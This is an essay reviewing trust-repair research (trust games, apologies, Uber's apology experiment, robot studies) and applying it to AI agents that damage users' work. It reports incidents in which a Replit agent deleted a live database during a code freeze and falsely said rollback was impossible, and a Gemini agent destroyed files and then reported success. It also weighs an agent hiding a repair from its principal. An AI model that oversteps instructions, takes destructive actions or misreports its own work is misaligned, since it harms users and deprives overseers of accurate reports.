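| Message before round 3 | Rounds 3–6, no lies | Rounds 3–6, after lies | Projected, no lies | Projected, after lies | Final rating, no lies | Final rating, after lies |
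|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 37% | 89% | 52% | 3.48 | 2.21 |
| Promise | 86% | 47% | 90% | 60% | 4.77 | 2.65 |
| Apology | 63% | 40% | 92% | 58% | 3.99 | 2.31 |
| Both | 81% | 52% | 86% | 73% | 4.85 | 2.64 |

When the partner had not lied, good conduct alone eventually restored trust. A promise sped up the recovery, raising the chance of passing in round three by 58 percentage points, but this advantage had almost disappeared by round six. The apology had no reliable effect on recovery. After lies, the promise raised the chance of passing in round three by only about seven percentage points.

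The lies themselves had a delayed effect. Among participants who received no later message, those who had been lied to were as likely to pass in round three as the others. They were 30 percentage points less likely to pass in round five and 36 points less likely in round six, because the others recovered faster. The model's estimate of the long-run gap is 37 points, with a standard error of 17.

The paper's conclusion that trust harmed by deception "never fully recovers" rests on that projection. For rounds three to six, the model is:

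logit(P) = α + A − B · e^(−δ(r − 3))

P is the chance that a participant passes in round r, and logit(P) is the natural logarithm of the odds of passing. α is the participant's general readiness to trust, and δ is the speed of recovery. In round three the exponential term equals 1, so recovery starts from α + A − B. The term then shrinks towards zero in later rounds, and the total approaches α + A. The lies lowered A, but A describes endless play, and the participants saw the partner behave well for only a few rounds. "Never" therefore means that a curve fitted to a short period levels off too low.

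The projection is less bleak for participants who received both a promise and an apology after the lies. They are projected to settle at 73%, compared with 86% for the matching group without lies. The two groups' final ratings stayed much further apart, but two of the four questions behind those ratings were about honesty and integrity, and a proven liar will score badly on those even after becoming reliable.

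The lies also cost participants money, because people who believed them passed more often in the first two rounds and lost what they passed. Among participants who received no later message, those who were lied to earned an average of $1.60 per round at this stage, compared with $3.10 for those who weren't. Some of the lasting distrust may come from the larger loss rather than the lie.

A short game between anonymous strangers can overstate or understate how well trust recovers in real relationships. Schweitzer and colleagues expect a breach to do more damage in an established relationship. They also note that their design favoured recovery, since everyone saw the partner's later good conduct, whereas a real victim may walk away and never see it. On the other hand, people who work together for years have far more chances to observe good conduct than the five in the game.

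Trust recovery also depends on the victim's beliefs. Haselhuhn, Schweitzer and Wood (2010), in *How Implicit Beliefs Influence Trust Recovery*, found that after an apology and good conduct, people who think moral character can change regain more trust in the person who deceived them than people who think it is fixed. A simple message could induce either belief. So deception probably isn't socially irreversible in the strong sense for everyone.

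### Restoring a file without telling anyone

The findings on lies are relevant to a choice that a fast undo creates. If the agent restores the colleague's draft before she returns from her meeting, the manager can tell her what happened or say nothing.

There is a reasonable case for not telling her. She has lost nothing that anyone could make good, and the news might only alarm her and make her check all her other files. People at work correct small slips all day without announcing them, and if someone reported every one, others would soon stop reading the reports. If the manager has already removed the agent's permission to delete, she has no new danger to guard against.

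The first reason to tell her what happened is that she still trusts the folder based on a false picture of it, and so can't decide for herself whether to keep private copies. The undo may also be less complete than the manager believes. If the snapshot was taken ten minutes before her last edit, she is the person most likely to notice the missing paragraph.

If she finds out later, she will probably see the deletion itself as a failure of competence. But she may see the agent's silence as concealment, which is a failure of integrity, and the experiments suggest that restoring what was lost does much less to repair trust after that kind of failure.

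On average, silence preserves more trust than telling her only if p × c < t, where t is the trust the firm loses by telling her, c is the trust it loses if she discovers the silence, and p is the chance that she does. If discovery would do eight times as much damage as telling her, the chance of discovery must be below one in eight. An agent that makes many small mistakes raises that chance. If each silent restoration has a 5% chance of coming out, the chance that at least one of twenty does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Discovering one would give her reason to wonder how many others there had been. The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out what the manager owes her regardless of the risk.

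The trust game supports this argument only indirectly, because the partner in the game made false statements rather than just keeping quiet. In an earlier working paper, Haselhuhn and colleagues count misleading omissions as deception. That seems right when the silence leaves someone with a false belief that affects her decisions. The game would apply more directly if the draft's owner asked the manager whether anything had happened to it and the manager said no.

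An agent that hides a repair from its own principal is much harder to defend. A manager who doesn't know about the deletion can't change the agent's settings or decide what to tell the colleague. The agent may also be wrong that it has repaired the damage. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user who asked Google's Gemini command-line agent to move some files into a new folder. The agent failed to create the folder but carried on as if it had succeeded, and destroyed the files one by one by moving them to a place that didn't exist. It then reported that this stage was complete. An agent with such a faulty record of its own actions could just as easily conclude that it had restored everything and had nothing to report.

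### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a company's live production database and then wrongly told the user that nobody could restore it. The user, Jason Lemkin, is the founder of SaaStr, which runs a community for entrepreneurs. He was building software with the agent and had declared a code freeze, which meant that it should change nothing. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's later admission that it had "panicked" and "violated your explicit trust and instructions".

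The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway. "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. According to SFist (2025), Replit confirmed that the data was back and attributed the agent's statement to "hallucination", the usual word for plausible but false AI output. A spokesperson told IT Brew that the company had since made the agent search Replit's documentation to make its answers more accurate.

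Observers disagreed about what kind of failure this was. Tom's Hardware wrote that the agent had apparently tried to cover up its actions and had "lied" (the quotation marks are the site's). The Stack thought the affair was overblown and suggested that Lemkin should have read the manual instead of taking the agent's word. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

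The false statement about the rollback looks more like an error than a lie. People who lie about a mistake usually make it sound smaller, but this statement made it sound worse. Replit's choice of remedy also suggests that it saw the problem as missing information. If that diagnosis was right, the false statement was a competence violation, even though the deletion during a code freeze may have been a different kind of violation.

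The trust game can't show whether people take such a statement as a lie. Its false messages were assurances about the sender's own next move, which a sender can hardly be mistaken about, but an honest speaker can be wrong about whether a database has a working backup. Desmet's results suggest that perceived intent matters most, so people probably take a false statement made in error as a lie mainly when they think the speaker knew it was false.

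An agent's confident wording may encourage that belief. A dramatic confession may do the same, because a user who has just read that the agent violated his trust has less reason to accept "hallucination" as an innocent explanation. Neither effect has been measured in this case. An honest error can also do as much harm as a lie to someone who acts on it. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have given up on data he could still recover.

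Lemkin's trust in Replit seems to have changed quickly. According to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, he wrote that he "will never trust @Replit again" when he saw no way to roll back. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, had called the deletion "unacceptable", promised a refund and begun separating development databases from live ones. Lemkin then praised the changes as "mega improvements". This shows that a victim saying trust has gone for good is poor evidence for the strong claim, especially before any repair. It doesn't show that he would let the agent near another live database, and nobody can say how much the recovered data, the refund and the new safeguards each contributed.

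### What a free undo can signal

The refund cost Replit money, but the agent lost nothing in the rollback. Undoing a loss and repaying it can leave the victim equally well off but give different evidence about the wrongdoer. Someone who repays $100 has to give up $100, but an agent can restore a file whether or not anyone at the firm cares about the person who lost it.

Trust also depends on whether the wrongdoer chose to repay. Desmet, de Cremer and van Dijk (2010), in *On the Psychology of Financial Compensations to Restore Fairness Transgressions*, found in a trust game that larger repayments produced more trust when the wrongdoer paid voluntarily, but not when a third party forced the payment. An automatic rollback resembles a forced payment because the system would run it whether or not the agent chose to.

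A signal can work without a large sacrifice, though. In Bottom's game, offering one free round left the partner 3.6 points worse off than going straight back to cooperation, but only 0.03 points worse off than continuing the stalemate. A partner who planned to cheat again could easily have made the same offer, yet it brought many students back to cooperation, perhaps because they responded more to the gesture than to the number of points given up.

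An undo can also show that somebody took care beforehand. If the manager set up hourly snapshots before letting the agent into the shared folder, the colleague may take the quick recovery as a sign of competence. She would put the recovery down to luck if the draft survived only because an old laptop happened to have a copy.

A rollback usually repairs the loss itself better than money does, since no payment would have given the colleague her proposal back by the next morning. Restitution is useful for what a rollback can't reverse, such as the hour she lost. The agent has no time or money of its own to give her for that hour, but the manager could give up some time that evening to help with the proposal. That help would acknowledge that she had still lost something after the file was restored.

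## What an apology does, and whether an agent can give one

The manager at the design firm could make up for the hour the colleague lost without mentioning the deletion. The colleague would finish her proposal on time, but she still wouldn't know whether the manager thinks anything wrong happened, whom the manager blames, or whether the agent will be back in the folder tomorrow. She could learn all of this from an apology. Someone who apologises properly admits the act, accepts responsibility for it, rejects it as wrong and undertakes to behave differently. An insurer that pays to repair a dented car restores the car but does none of these things.

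### What an apology adds to restitution

In *Relations in Public* (1971), the sociologist Erving Goffman described apologising as splitting oneself into a part that did the wrong and a part that sides with the injured person and condemns it. A manager who says "I should never have let it delete files" admits the wrong and condemns it in the same sentence. Goffman treated the apology as one move in what he called a remedial interchange. The injured person normally replies with something like "that's all right", and the matter stays unresolved until they do. He also observed that people can offer little more than some form of "I'm sorry", whether they have interrupted someone, taken up too much of their time, or run over them or their dog.

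The philosopher Nick Smith set a far higher standard in *I Was Wrong* (2008), which describes a "categorical apology" with twelve features. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) summarises them for a study of chatbots. The apologiser describes in detail what happened, accepts blame for it, and is the right person to do so. They name each harm instead of apologising for a smaller one, and identify the moral principle they broke, which both they and the victim hold. They treat the victim as a moral agent and make sure the apology reaches them. They no longer endorse what they did, whatever the circumstances were, and commit to reform. Their intentions are sincere, and they feel fitting emotions such as guilt and sympathy.

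Smith offers this as a benchmark, not a definition, so an apology can lack several features and still be worth having. A recorded message that apologises for keeping callers on hold has about two of the twelve features, since it acknowledges the delay and reaches the people affected.

Margaret Urban Walker's *Moral Repair* (2006) explains why repayment alone does not fully repair a wrong. Walker argues that people who live together rely on confidence in shared standards, trust that others will respect them, and hope that this will continue. A wrong can damage all three even if the victim is fully repaid. Lange (2026) notes in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* that, on Walker's account, wrongdoers owe acknowledgement as well as compensation. The design firm owes its client that acknowledgement because it broke a standard of discretion that the client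 had assumed both sides held.

### Forgiveness and irreversible acts

In *The Human Condition* (1958), the political philosopher Hannah Arendt argued that forgiveness is the remedy for the irreversibility of action. She distinguished acting among other people from making things. Someone who makes a table can break it up, but someone who speaks or acts among others sets off responses they can't foresee or take back. Without forgiveness, people would be bound forever by the consequences of a single deed. Arendt paired forgiveness with promising, which gives people something to rely on in an uncertain future. Both require other people, because nobody can forgive themselves or be bound by a promise made only to themselves.

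In Arendt's terms, the shared folder is like the table, and the firm can repair it by restoring a snapshot. Sending the note to the client was an action among people, and the firm can only hope the client forgives it.

This falls short of social irreversibility in the strong sense. Arendt held that no one can undo a deed, but that people can carry on together if the injured party forgives, even without forgetting. Forgiving someone means giving up resentment about what they did, which doesn't require taking the risk of trusting them in the future. The colleague might forgive the manager completely and still keep private copies of her drafts.

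Arendt also thought that people forgive a deed for the sake of the person who did it. If an agent did it, there is no obvious person for whose sake they would forgive it. She meant forgiveness for everyday trespasses, often committed unknowingly, not for extreme crimes or deliberate evil. A deletion by a badly configured agent is well within that limit.

*Sorry, Not Sorry* cites a meta-analysis of 175 studies in which an apology was one of the strongest predictors of forgiveness, stronger than any characteristic of the people or their relationship. The paper adds that an apology generally resolves a conflict only if the injured person finds it sincere.

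### Which parts of an apology people value

In *An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies*, Lewicki, Polin and Lount (2016) divided an apology into six components and compared them. They reused the story of the job applicant and the faulty tax return. In one experiment, 333 adults recruited online learned only which components her apology contained. In the other, 422 undergraduates read the components as sentences, such as "I was wrong in what I did". Both groups rated from 1 to 5 how effective, credible and adequate the apology would be.

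Apologies with more components generally scored higher. According to *The six elements of an effective apology, according to science* (2016), a summary from Ohio State University, the components ranked as follows:

1. Acknowledging responsibility
2. Offering to repair the damage
3. Expressing regret, explaining what went wrong and promising not to repeat it (roughly tied)
4. Asking for forgiveness

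Half the participants believed the applicant had acted from ignorance, and half believed she had acted on purpose. Apologies for the deliberate act scored lower overall, but the relative value of their components stayed the same.

An agent that has restored a deleted file has made the repair, which is the second item on the list. But nobody has yet said whose fault the deletion was, and that acknowledgment is the most valued component of an apology.

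The experiments compared apologies with one another, so they don't measure how much an apology improves on a silent undo. Participants also had to judge how well an apology would work. The Association for Psychological Science's *Effective Apologies Include Six Elements* cites separate research by De Cremer and colleagues, who found that people react less positively to an apology than they expect to. The ranking of the apologies may still be right even if the scores are too high.

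### Why a sincere apology may need to cost something

Anyone can say "sorry", including someone who intends to do the same thing again. Economists and biologists treat this as a signalling problem. A signal is informative only if honest and dishonest senders behave differently, and one way to make them do so is to require a sacrifice that only honest senders are willing to make.

Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, worked this out for apologies. Suppose a wrongdoer gains b_e from the wrong, whether or not it was deliberate. If the victim continues the relationship, each later round of cooperation is worth b_c to each of them, and after every round there is a probability w that another follows. The expected number of later rounds is w/(1 − w). An exploiter will pay no more for an apology than one exploitation is worth, whereas a sincere wrongdoer will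 pay anything up to the value of the future relationship. An apology that costs a therefore separates the two if:

b_e < a < b_c · w/(1 − w)

Suppose the wrongdoer gained 4 points from the wrong and cooperation is worth 3 points a round. If w is 0.8, the wrongdoer can expect four more rounds worth 12 points, so an apology is convincing if the wrongdoer gives up between 4 and 12 points to make it. If w is 0.5, future rounds are worth only 3 points, and no amount satisfies the inequality. A stranger who expects never to deal with the wrongdoer again therefore can't learn much from any apology, however much the wrongdoer gives up. The movers who received dozens of emails from an agent about one office move were close to this position.

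Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, explain that requiring the same sacrifice from everyone who apologises can deter fakers without deterring sincere people, because a faker will soon offend again and have to repeat the sacrifice. In their simulations of a repeated game, the sacrifice mattered most when remorse was easy to fake. If fake apologies succeeded 95% of the time, sincere apology was most likely to evolve when apologising meant giving up 0.4 points, a fifth of what a player earned from a round of mutual cooperation. If they succeeded 90% of the time, the best amount was 0.2 points. When fakes were easier to detect than that, requiring a sacrifice only hurt the sincere. The simulations concerned the evolution of guilt, but a language model can write fluent remorse on request, which suggests that its users are in the situation where it matters most that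 an apology requires a sacrifice.

Ohtsubo and Watanabe also tested whether victims find an apology more sincere when the offender gives something up to make it. In their first experiment, 60 Japanese students imagined that a friend had returned a borrowed dictionary a week late. They rated the friend's apology as more sincere if the friend also bought them lunch (d = 0.88 standard deviations). The free lunch might have just put them in a better mood, so the second experiment, with 77 students, used sacrifices that didn't benefit the victim, such as changing a flight to apologise sooner. The effect was just as large (d = 1.04).

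In the third experiment, which used real money, each of 42 students learned that an unseen partner had kept 800 of 1,000 yen and given them 200. Each then received a handwritten message: "I am sorry but I had no choice." Half the students believed the partner had copied it from a free selection, and the other half believed the partner had paid the experimenter 500 yen for permission to write it. Those who believed the partner had paid found the message much more sincere (d = 1.11), although they received none of the 500 yen. When they could send a complaint, seven of the 21 students who received the free apology did so, compared with one of the 21 who received the paid one.

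Victims also cared whether the wrongdoer had chosen the inconvenience. In a follow-up with written scenarios, an apology scored 4.67 out of 5 for sincerity when the wrongdoer had waited outside the victim's workplace for an hour. It scored 3.41 when a train accident had stranded the wrongdoer for an hour, no better than an apology that involved no inconvenience (3.83).

A victim can believe an apology is sincere and still decide that the relationship isn't worth the risk. In earlier research, costly apologies for unintended harm seemed more sincere but did not make people more forgiving. Ohtsubo and Higuchi tried to replicate this pattern in *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*. They did not find it, but cost was still more closely tied to perceived sincerity than to forgiveness.

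### Apologies to 1.5 million Uber riders

Halperin, Ho and colleagues tested the signalling argument on real customers in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (2019). In 2017, they followed 1.5 million Uber riders in large American cities who had had a late trip. A trip counted as late if it was among the worst 5% for its city, which usually meant arriving 10 to 15 minutes later than estimated. Three of the four researchers worked for Uber at the time.

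An hour after the trip, the rider received one of seven emails or none. Three emails contained only an apology. The basic one said the trip had taken longer than estimated and that this was not acceptable. Another admitted that the bad estimate was Uber's fault, and the third promised that the company was working on better estimates. Three more emails combined these messages with a $5 coupon, and the last contained a coupon and no apology. The table shows the estimated change in each group's later spending, after subtracting any coupons, compared with riders who received no email. The standard errors range from 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points.

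| Email | First 7 days | First 84 days |
|---|---|---|
| Basic apology | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Admission of fault | +0.6% | −0.6% |
| Promise to improve | −0.2% | −1.4% |
| Coupon only | +1.5% | +0.8% |
| Basic apology and coupon | +1.5% | +0.9% |
| Admission of fault and coupon | +1.3% | +1.1% |
| Promise to improve and coupon | +0.8% | −0.6% |

An apology without a coupon made no reliable difference in the first week, and all three estimates were negative by the end. The coupon helped, but adding an apology to it did not help further. The promise looks like the least successful message with or without a coupon, although several of these differences are within the margin of error.

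Even the coupon repaired only part of the damage. An earlier analysis by the same team found that riders who had a very late trip spent 5–10% less than similar riders who arrived on time. If the figures are comparable, a 1.5% gain recovered between 15% and 30% of the loss. Riders opened only about 30% of the emails, so the effect on those who read an apology could have been larger. Spending is also an imperfect measure of trust, because a rider with no good alternative may keep using a service they no longer trust.

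Halperin and colleagues varied whether riders received further apologies after a second and a third late trip. A first apology with a coupon had raised spending by about 2% in the short term. Another apology after a second late trip made no difference. After a third late trip, riders who received a third apology with a coupon spent less than those who had received only two apologies. The researchers suggest that customers hear an apology as a promise that the problem won't recur, and judge the company more harshly when it does.

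The paper reports that $5 coupons sent after a late trip did better than those sent at random times, which suggests that they were more than a discount that would raise spending at any time. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because riders could use the random coupons several times in a week, and each use would reduce spending net of coupons. An independent experiment at Via, a rival company, is better evidence. There, too, a coupon after a bad ride raised spending, while a random coupon and an apology without a coupon had no significant effect.

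Halperin and colleagues cite a study of an online auction site in which a plain apology was better than an offer of money at persuading buyers to change a bad rating. They suggest the buyers may have seen the offer as a bribe.

### Whether an agent meets the conditions

An agent's apology would work as these theories describe only if the agent can regret what it did, suffer a loss for it, remember it and keep a promise about it.

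Regret is the hardest condition to assess, because no test can settle whether an AI model feels anything. Ashktorab and colleagues avoid the issue by studying "quasi-apologies", their term for words that would count as an apology if a person said them sincerely. But the recipient's doubts matter even if that question stays open. About two-thirds of their participants' comments on the subject described chatbots as lacking human qualities such as emotion or consciousness. In *Sincerity Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, a simulation of meetings between victims and offenders, people judged an apology more sincere if they thought the offender was suffering and accepted responsibility. The empathy they saw in the offender made no reliable difference. Sympathetic words may therefore do little for listeners who believe the speaker can't suffer.

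Some of the features of an apology that Smith identifies don't require feelings. An agent can give a detailed record of what it did, and may have a better one than any human colleague, but the record has to be accurate. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails said it had knowingly violated an instruction when it may have lost the instruction, and Replit's agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

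The condition about cost is easier to judge. An office agent has no money or spare time to give up. A longer apology takes a little more computing, which the principal pays for. The principal could withdraw some of the agent's permissions as a penalty, but the agent wouldn't have chosen that cost, so it would resemble the train accident more than the hour's wait. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* describes computer models in which apologies between software agents support cooperation, provided the offending agent bears the cost itself. The designer of such a model gives each agent a score that it can lose, whereas the agent in the shared folder has nothing comparable to lose.

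An apology that takes little effort could still be informative if agents apologised only when they were at fault. But according to Ashktorab and colleagues, chatbots tend to take the blame for anything that displeases the user. Suppose a chatbot apologises after 98% of complaints when it was wrong and after 95% when it was right. Its apology then multiplies the odds that it was wrong by 98/95, or about 1.03, so the user learns almost nothing from it.

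An agent's memory depends on how its software is set up. An agent can keep a rule more dependably than a person if the software loads the rule from a file before every job. It can also lose a rule, as Yue's agent apparently did. Lange raises a deeper difficulty about AI companions. A provider can replace the underlying model overnight while the conversation history stays in place, which he calls continuity of the record and not of the participant. Continuity of the record may be enough for the colleague, since she needs the rule about deletion to survive and probably cares less whether the same agent is following it.

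Promising is the weakest part of an agent's apology. When an agent writes "I won't delete anything again", the sentence doesn't change what the agent can do. Someone has to store the rule or remove the permission. Removing the permission is a firmer guarantee than most human promises because it doesn't depend on anyone's good intentions, but the manager gives that guarantee and could reverse it the next day. If nobody changes anything, the agent's promise only raises expectations, and the Uber experiment suggests that this may make people react worse to the next failure.

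### Apologies that work on the listener

A defender of agents' apologies can reply that none of this matters if the listener feels better. People do respond to apologies that involve no sacrifice and repair nothing. *Sorries seem to have the harder words* describes an experiment by Ohbuchi and colleagues in which participants performed badly because of a research assistant's errors. They felt better and behaved less aggressively towards her if she apologised, even when she did so in private and their poor evaluation stood. But she was human, and they may have assumed she meant it.

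Ashktorab and colleagues tested which kinds of apology people prefer from a chatbot. Their 162 participants watched a fictional user named Alice discover one of three mistakes. The chatbot gave the wrong time for a reservation, cited an article that didn't exist, or suggested she become a nurse or teacher because she was a woman. Participants then saw two replies and chose the better one. A rote reply contained only "I'm sorry" before the fix. An explanatory reply also gave the cause, such as an overlooked time zone. An empathic reply described the effect on Alice, such as wasted time. The fix was the same in every version.

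| Mistake | Order of preference | How clear the order was |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | Every difference was statistically clear |
| Invented article | Explanatory, empathic, rote | No difference was statistically clear |
| Biased career advice | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic clearly led; the other two were not reliably different |

Across all three mistakes, people preferred explanatory apologies to empathic ones and liked rote ones least. About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they valued the explanation. Of those who rejected one, 12% thought it made excuses or shifted the blame. This was a particular problem with the biased advice, where the chatbot attributed its assumption to its training data. People can therefore learn what went wrong from an explanation and still feel that nobody has taken responsibility.

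Participants who thought chatbots had little capacity for thought or feeling were more likely to favour empathic apologies. This supports the defender's reply, because these people evidently didn't need to believe the chatbot had feelings to prefer considerate wording. But some participants who rejected empathic apologies found them patronising, grovelling or fake.

The study measured which of two texts people liked better, not whether they trusted the chatbot afterwards. It had no version without an apology, every reply included a successful fix, and Alice was always satisfied. The results can help choose between styles of apology, but they don't show that any style repairs trust. Experiments with robots have measured trust more directly.

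An apology that only makes the listener feel better can also be risky. If the agent's apology persuades the colleague to leave her only draft in the folder again, and nobody has fixed the fault, the apology has put her work at risk. Even signs of forgiveness can mislead. *When Saying Sorry May Not Help* reports an experiment in which people considered social rejections that came with or without an apology. The apology did not reduce hurt feelings, and rejections with one seemed less sincere (3.29 against 4.10), but people who received an apology felt obliged to say that they forgave the other person. A user who types "no problem" to an agent may likewise be following a social habit.

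When an agent makes a trivial error, a short "sorry" is ordinary politeness, much like what people say when they bump into each other, and nobody expects it to restore trust. Apologizing becomes difficult when the harm is serious enough that someone wants an answer from whoever is responsible.

### Apologising on an agent's behalf

Alternatively, a person can apologise in the agent's place. Smith requires the apologiser to have the standing to accept blame, and in the shared-folder case the manager has it. The manager delegated the tidying and decided what the agent could touch, and the client received the note from the manager's address. The manager can also meet the conditions the agent could not, by giving up an evening, remembering what happened and changing the settings so that a promise is kept.

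Many users look for someone other than the software to blame. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked whether chatbots are responsible for what they do, participants pointed to the humans behind the chatbots in 31% of their explanations. In another 39%, they described the chatbot as mere code that can't act by itself. If only the agent apologized, such people would still expect an apology from someone else.

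The developer is better placed to apologise when the product is at fault. Replit's chief executive, for example, answered publicly for the deleted database. Often the developer and the user are both at fault, and each owes an apology for a different thing. The developer can apologise to the manager for software that loses instructions, but only the manager can apologise to the colleague for trusting it with her work.

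A human apology can still fall short of the standard. MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator gave Shambaugh only a conditional apology, but Smith requires an unconditional one. The operator also risked little by apologising, because someone nobody can identify has no reputation to lose and can't be held to a promise. The agent had risked even less when it apologised earlier.

Saying "the AI did it" is another common way to fail. It may be a correct explanation, but it leaves out the acknowledgement of responsibility that Lewicki and colleagues' participants valued most. The manager could instead say, "I let it delete files without checking what was in there." This accepts blame for a decision the manager made, and doesn't suggest that anybody meant to destroy the draft.

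Lange argues that no apology of this kind is available for AI companions, apps such as Replika in which people hold long personal conversations with an artificial character. In February 2023 Replika's maker, Luka, removed sexual role play in an update. Users found characters they had known for months or years "cold" and "distant", and many felt betrayed. According to Lange, the relationship involves three parties, although it seems to involve two, because the provider decides from outside how the character behaves. The character can't answer for the update because the provider made it, and the provider is not a party to the conversation in which the user's trust developed.

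He calls the result structural irreconcilability. Friends may fail to reconcile because one of them refuses to apologise, but they could have reconciled, whereas on this view nobody inside a relationship with a companion app could ever acknowledge the wrong. When the company apologises publicly, it addresses the user as a customer. Even reversing the update would not help, because that would be another product decision by the same company. This argument goes well beyond the weak claim about social irreversibility and comes close to the strong one.

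The argument is persuasive about the character but less so about the company. People do accept apologies from organisations, and a provider could write to its users, admit what the update did to them and give them a say over the next one. Lange himself proposes advance notice of such changes and opt-out periods, though he regards these as partial substitutes. Whether these measures would be enough depends on whom the user trusted. A user who trusted only the character has nobody to forgive, but one who knew all along that a company ran it might forgive the company.

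The colleague at the design firm is in a better position, because she already works with the person who can answer for the agent. The manager's position is more like the companion user's. Lange extends his argument to personal assistants with long memories that people come to depend on, and the provider can change the firm's agent at any time. If an update made the agent careless with files again, the manager could apologise to the colleague and remove the agent's access, but couldn't promise her how the next version would behave.

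## How trust in machines recovers after an error

Most of the experiments on restitution, promises and good conduct involved one person wronging another. People might forgive an AI agent more easily than a colleague because few think it means harm, or less easily because many expect a computer to get things right. Researchers have studied this mainly with robots, which they program to fail and then to apologise, explain or fix the problem. None of the machines described here had access to anyone's files or email, so the results apply to an office agent only by analogy.

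### A robot that broke its promise

Kim and colleagues had found, with a job applicant, that apologies suit failures of competence and denials suit failures of integrity. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don’t Believe You*, tested whether this also holds for a robot. Eighty-two people played ten one-minute rounds of a shooting game against a small humanoid robot called Echo. At set times, one player received a bonus, which they could use either to collect extra points or to freeze the opponent for 15 seconds.

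Before the third round, Echo promised not to freeze the participant, then froze them anyway. For half the participants, it exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, which made the broken promise look like clumsiness. For the rest, it cheered, "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, Echo either apologised or denied pressing the button.

In the next round, the participant received a bonus and could retaliate. Freezing Echo was a poor move because it earned participants an average of 58 points, compared with 90 for the alternative.

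| What Echo said | Participants who froze Echo at the first chance | Trust after the game (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong button, then an apology | 14% | 3.54 |
| Wrong button, then a denial | 29% | 2.73 |
| A cheer, then an apology | 30% | 2.88 |
| A cheer, then a denial | 60% | Not reliably different from the other groups |

The trust ratings partly matched the human pattern. After the "wrong button" excuse, an apology scored clearly higher than a denial. After the cheer, the denial scored slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance.

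After the cheer, participants retaliated most in response to the denial, which did not fit the pattern. This is probably because they had just heard Echo celebrate and knew the denial was false, whereas the evidence against the job applicant was only hearsay. An agent that denies an action recorded in its own log is in Echo's position. The retaliation was brief, and the groups no longer differed reliably by the second and third bonuses. Every participant heard either an apology or a denial, so the experiment can't show whether either was better than silence.

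### Repeated failures and the small effect of words

Later experiments conflicted on whether a robot's apology repairs trust. In *Having The Right Attitude* (2022), Esterwood and Robert counted three studies in which it did and three in which it did not. Their *Three Strikes and you are out!* (2023) examined repeated failures. According to the summary in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), none of the robot's apologies, denials, explanations or promises fully restored its trustworthiness after three violations.

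That result doesn't clearly support the strong claim about social irreversibility, because the robot kept failing. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *When Robots Say No* that trust may not have had time to recover before the next violation. The experiment therefore shows that words can't repair trust as fast as continuing failures damage it, but leaves open whether a long run of good work would restore it.

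Esterwood and Robert's 2025 meta-analysis pooled 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared attempts to repair trust with no attempt. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports that apologies and explanations worked best but that the overall effect was small. Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful". Comparing a repair attempt with saying nothing doesn't measure how far trust recovers. If later good work restores trust in both groups, an apology will seem to have done little even though trust has recovered.

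How much recovery an experiment finds can also depend on whether it compares trust with its level before people worked with the machine or just before the error. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on a building site. Their average trust was 65.3 out of 100 before they worked with it, 76.5 after it delivered some bricks and 57.0 after it failed. The robot then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, and trust rose to 65.6.

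The researchers describe this as a 44% recovery, because trust regained 8.6 of the 19.5 points it had lost since its peak. But 65.6 is almost exactly where the students had started. So the apology could be said to have repaired less than half the damage or all of it, depending on whether that score is compared with the peak or the starting score.

On the second task, counting the remaining bricks, the apology recovered 38% of the lost trust, which ended at 61.0, below its starting level. The apologies improved the robot's perceived friendliness more than its perceived competence, which suggests that students liked it again before they regained confidence in its work. The study had no comparison group that received no apology, so it is unknown how much trust would have returned anyway.

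Promising to do better is risky for a machine that may fail again. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) summarises two earlier experiments. In one, a promise raised trust more than an explanation did. In the other, a robot that promised and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded to its failure. Uber's customers reacted similarly to repeated apologies.

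### Explaining an error, a choice or a refusal

An explanation can reveal that a machine worked as intended. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) sent 44 students on two simulated military missions behind a guide that was supposed to detect explosives. On each mission, a harmless explosion went off a few metres ahead of them. After one, the guide said its sensor had been too weak to detect the device. After the other, it said it had knowingly taken the quickest route because they were losing time.

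Participants rated the guide three times on each mission. The ratings of benevolence asked whether the guide had the participant's interests at heart.

| Rating (out of 5) | Explanation | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability | Choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | Error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence | Choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
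| Integrity | Error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | Choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the guide admitted an error, its perceived integrity and benevolence returned almost to their earlier levels. After it admitted that it had acted by choice, perceived integrity hardly changed and perceived benevolence fell further. Participants had learned that the guide would risk their safety to save time, even though it had neither lied nor acted selfishly. An honest explanation can therefore lower trust, and sometimes it should. If an agent deleted a colleague's draft because the manager had set it to value a tidy folder over caution, the colleague would be right to trust the arrangement less once she knew.

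Ability recovered only partly even after the better explanation. That is a sensible reaction, since nobody had repaired the sensor.

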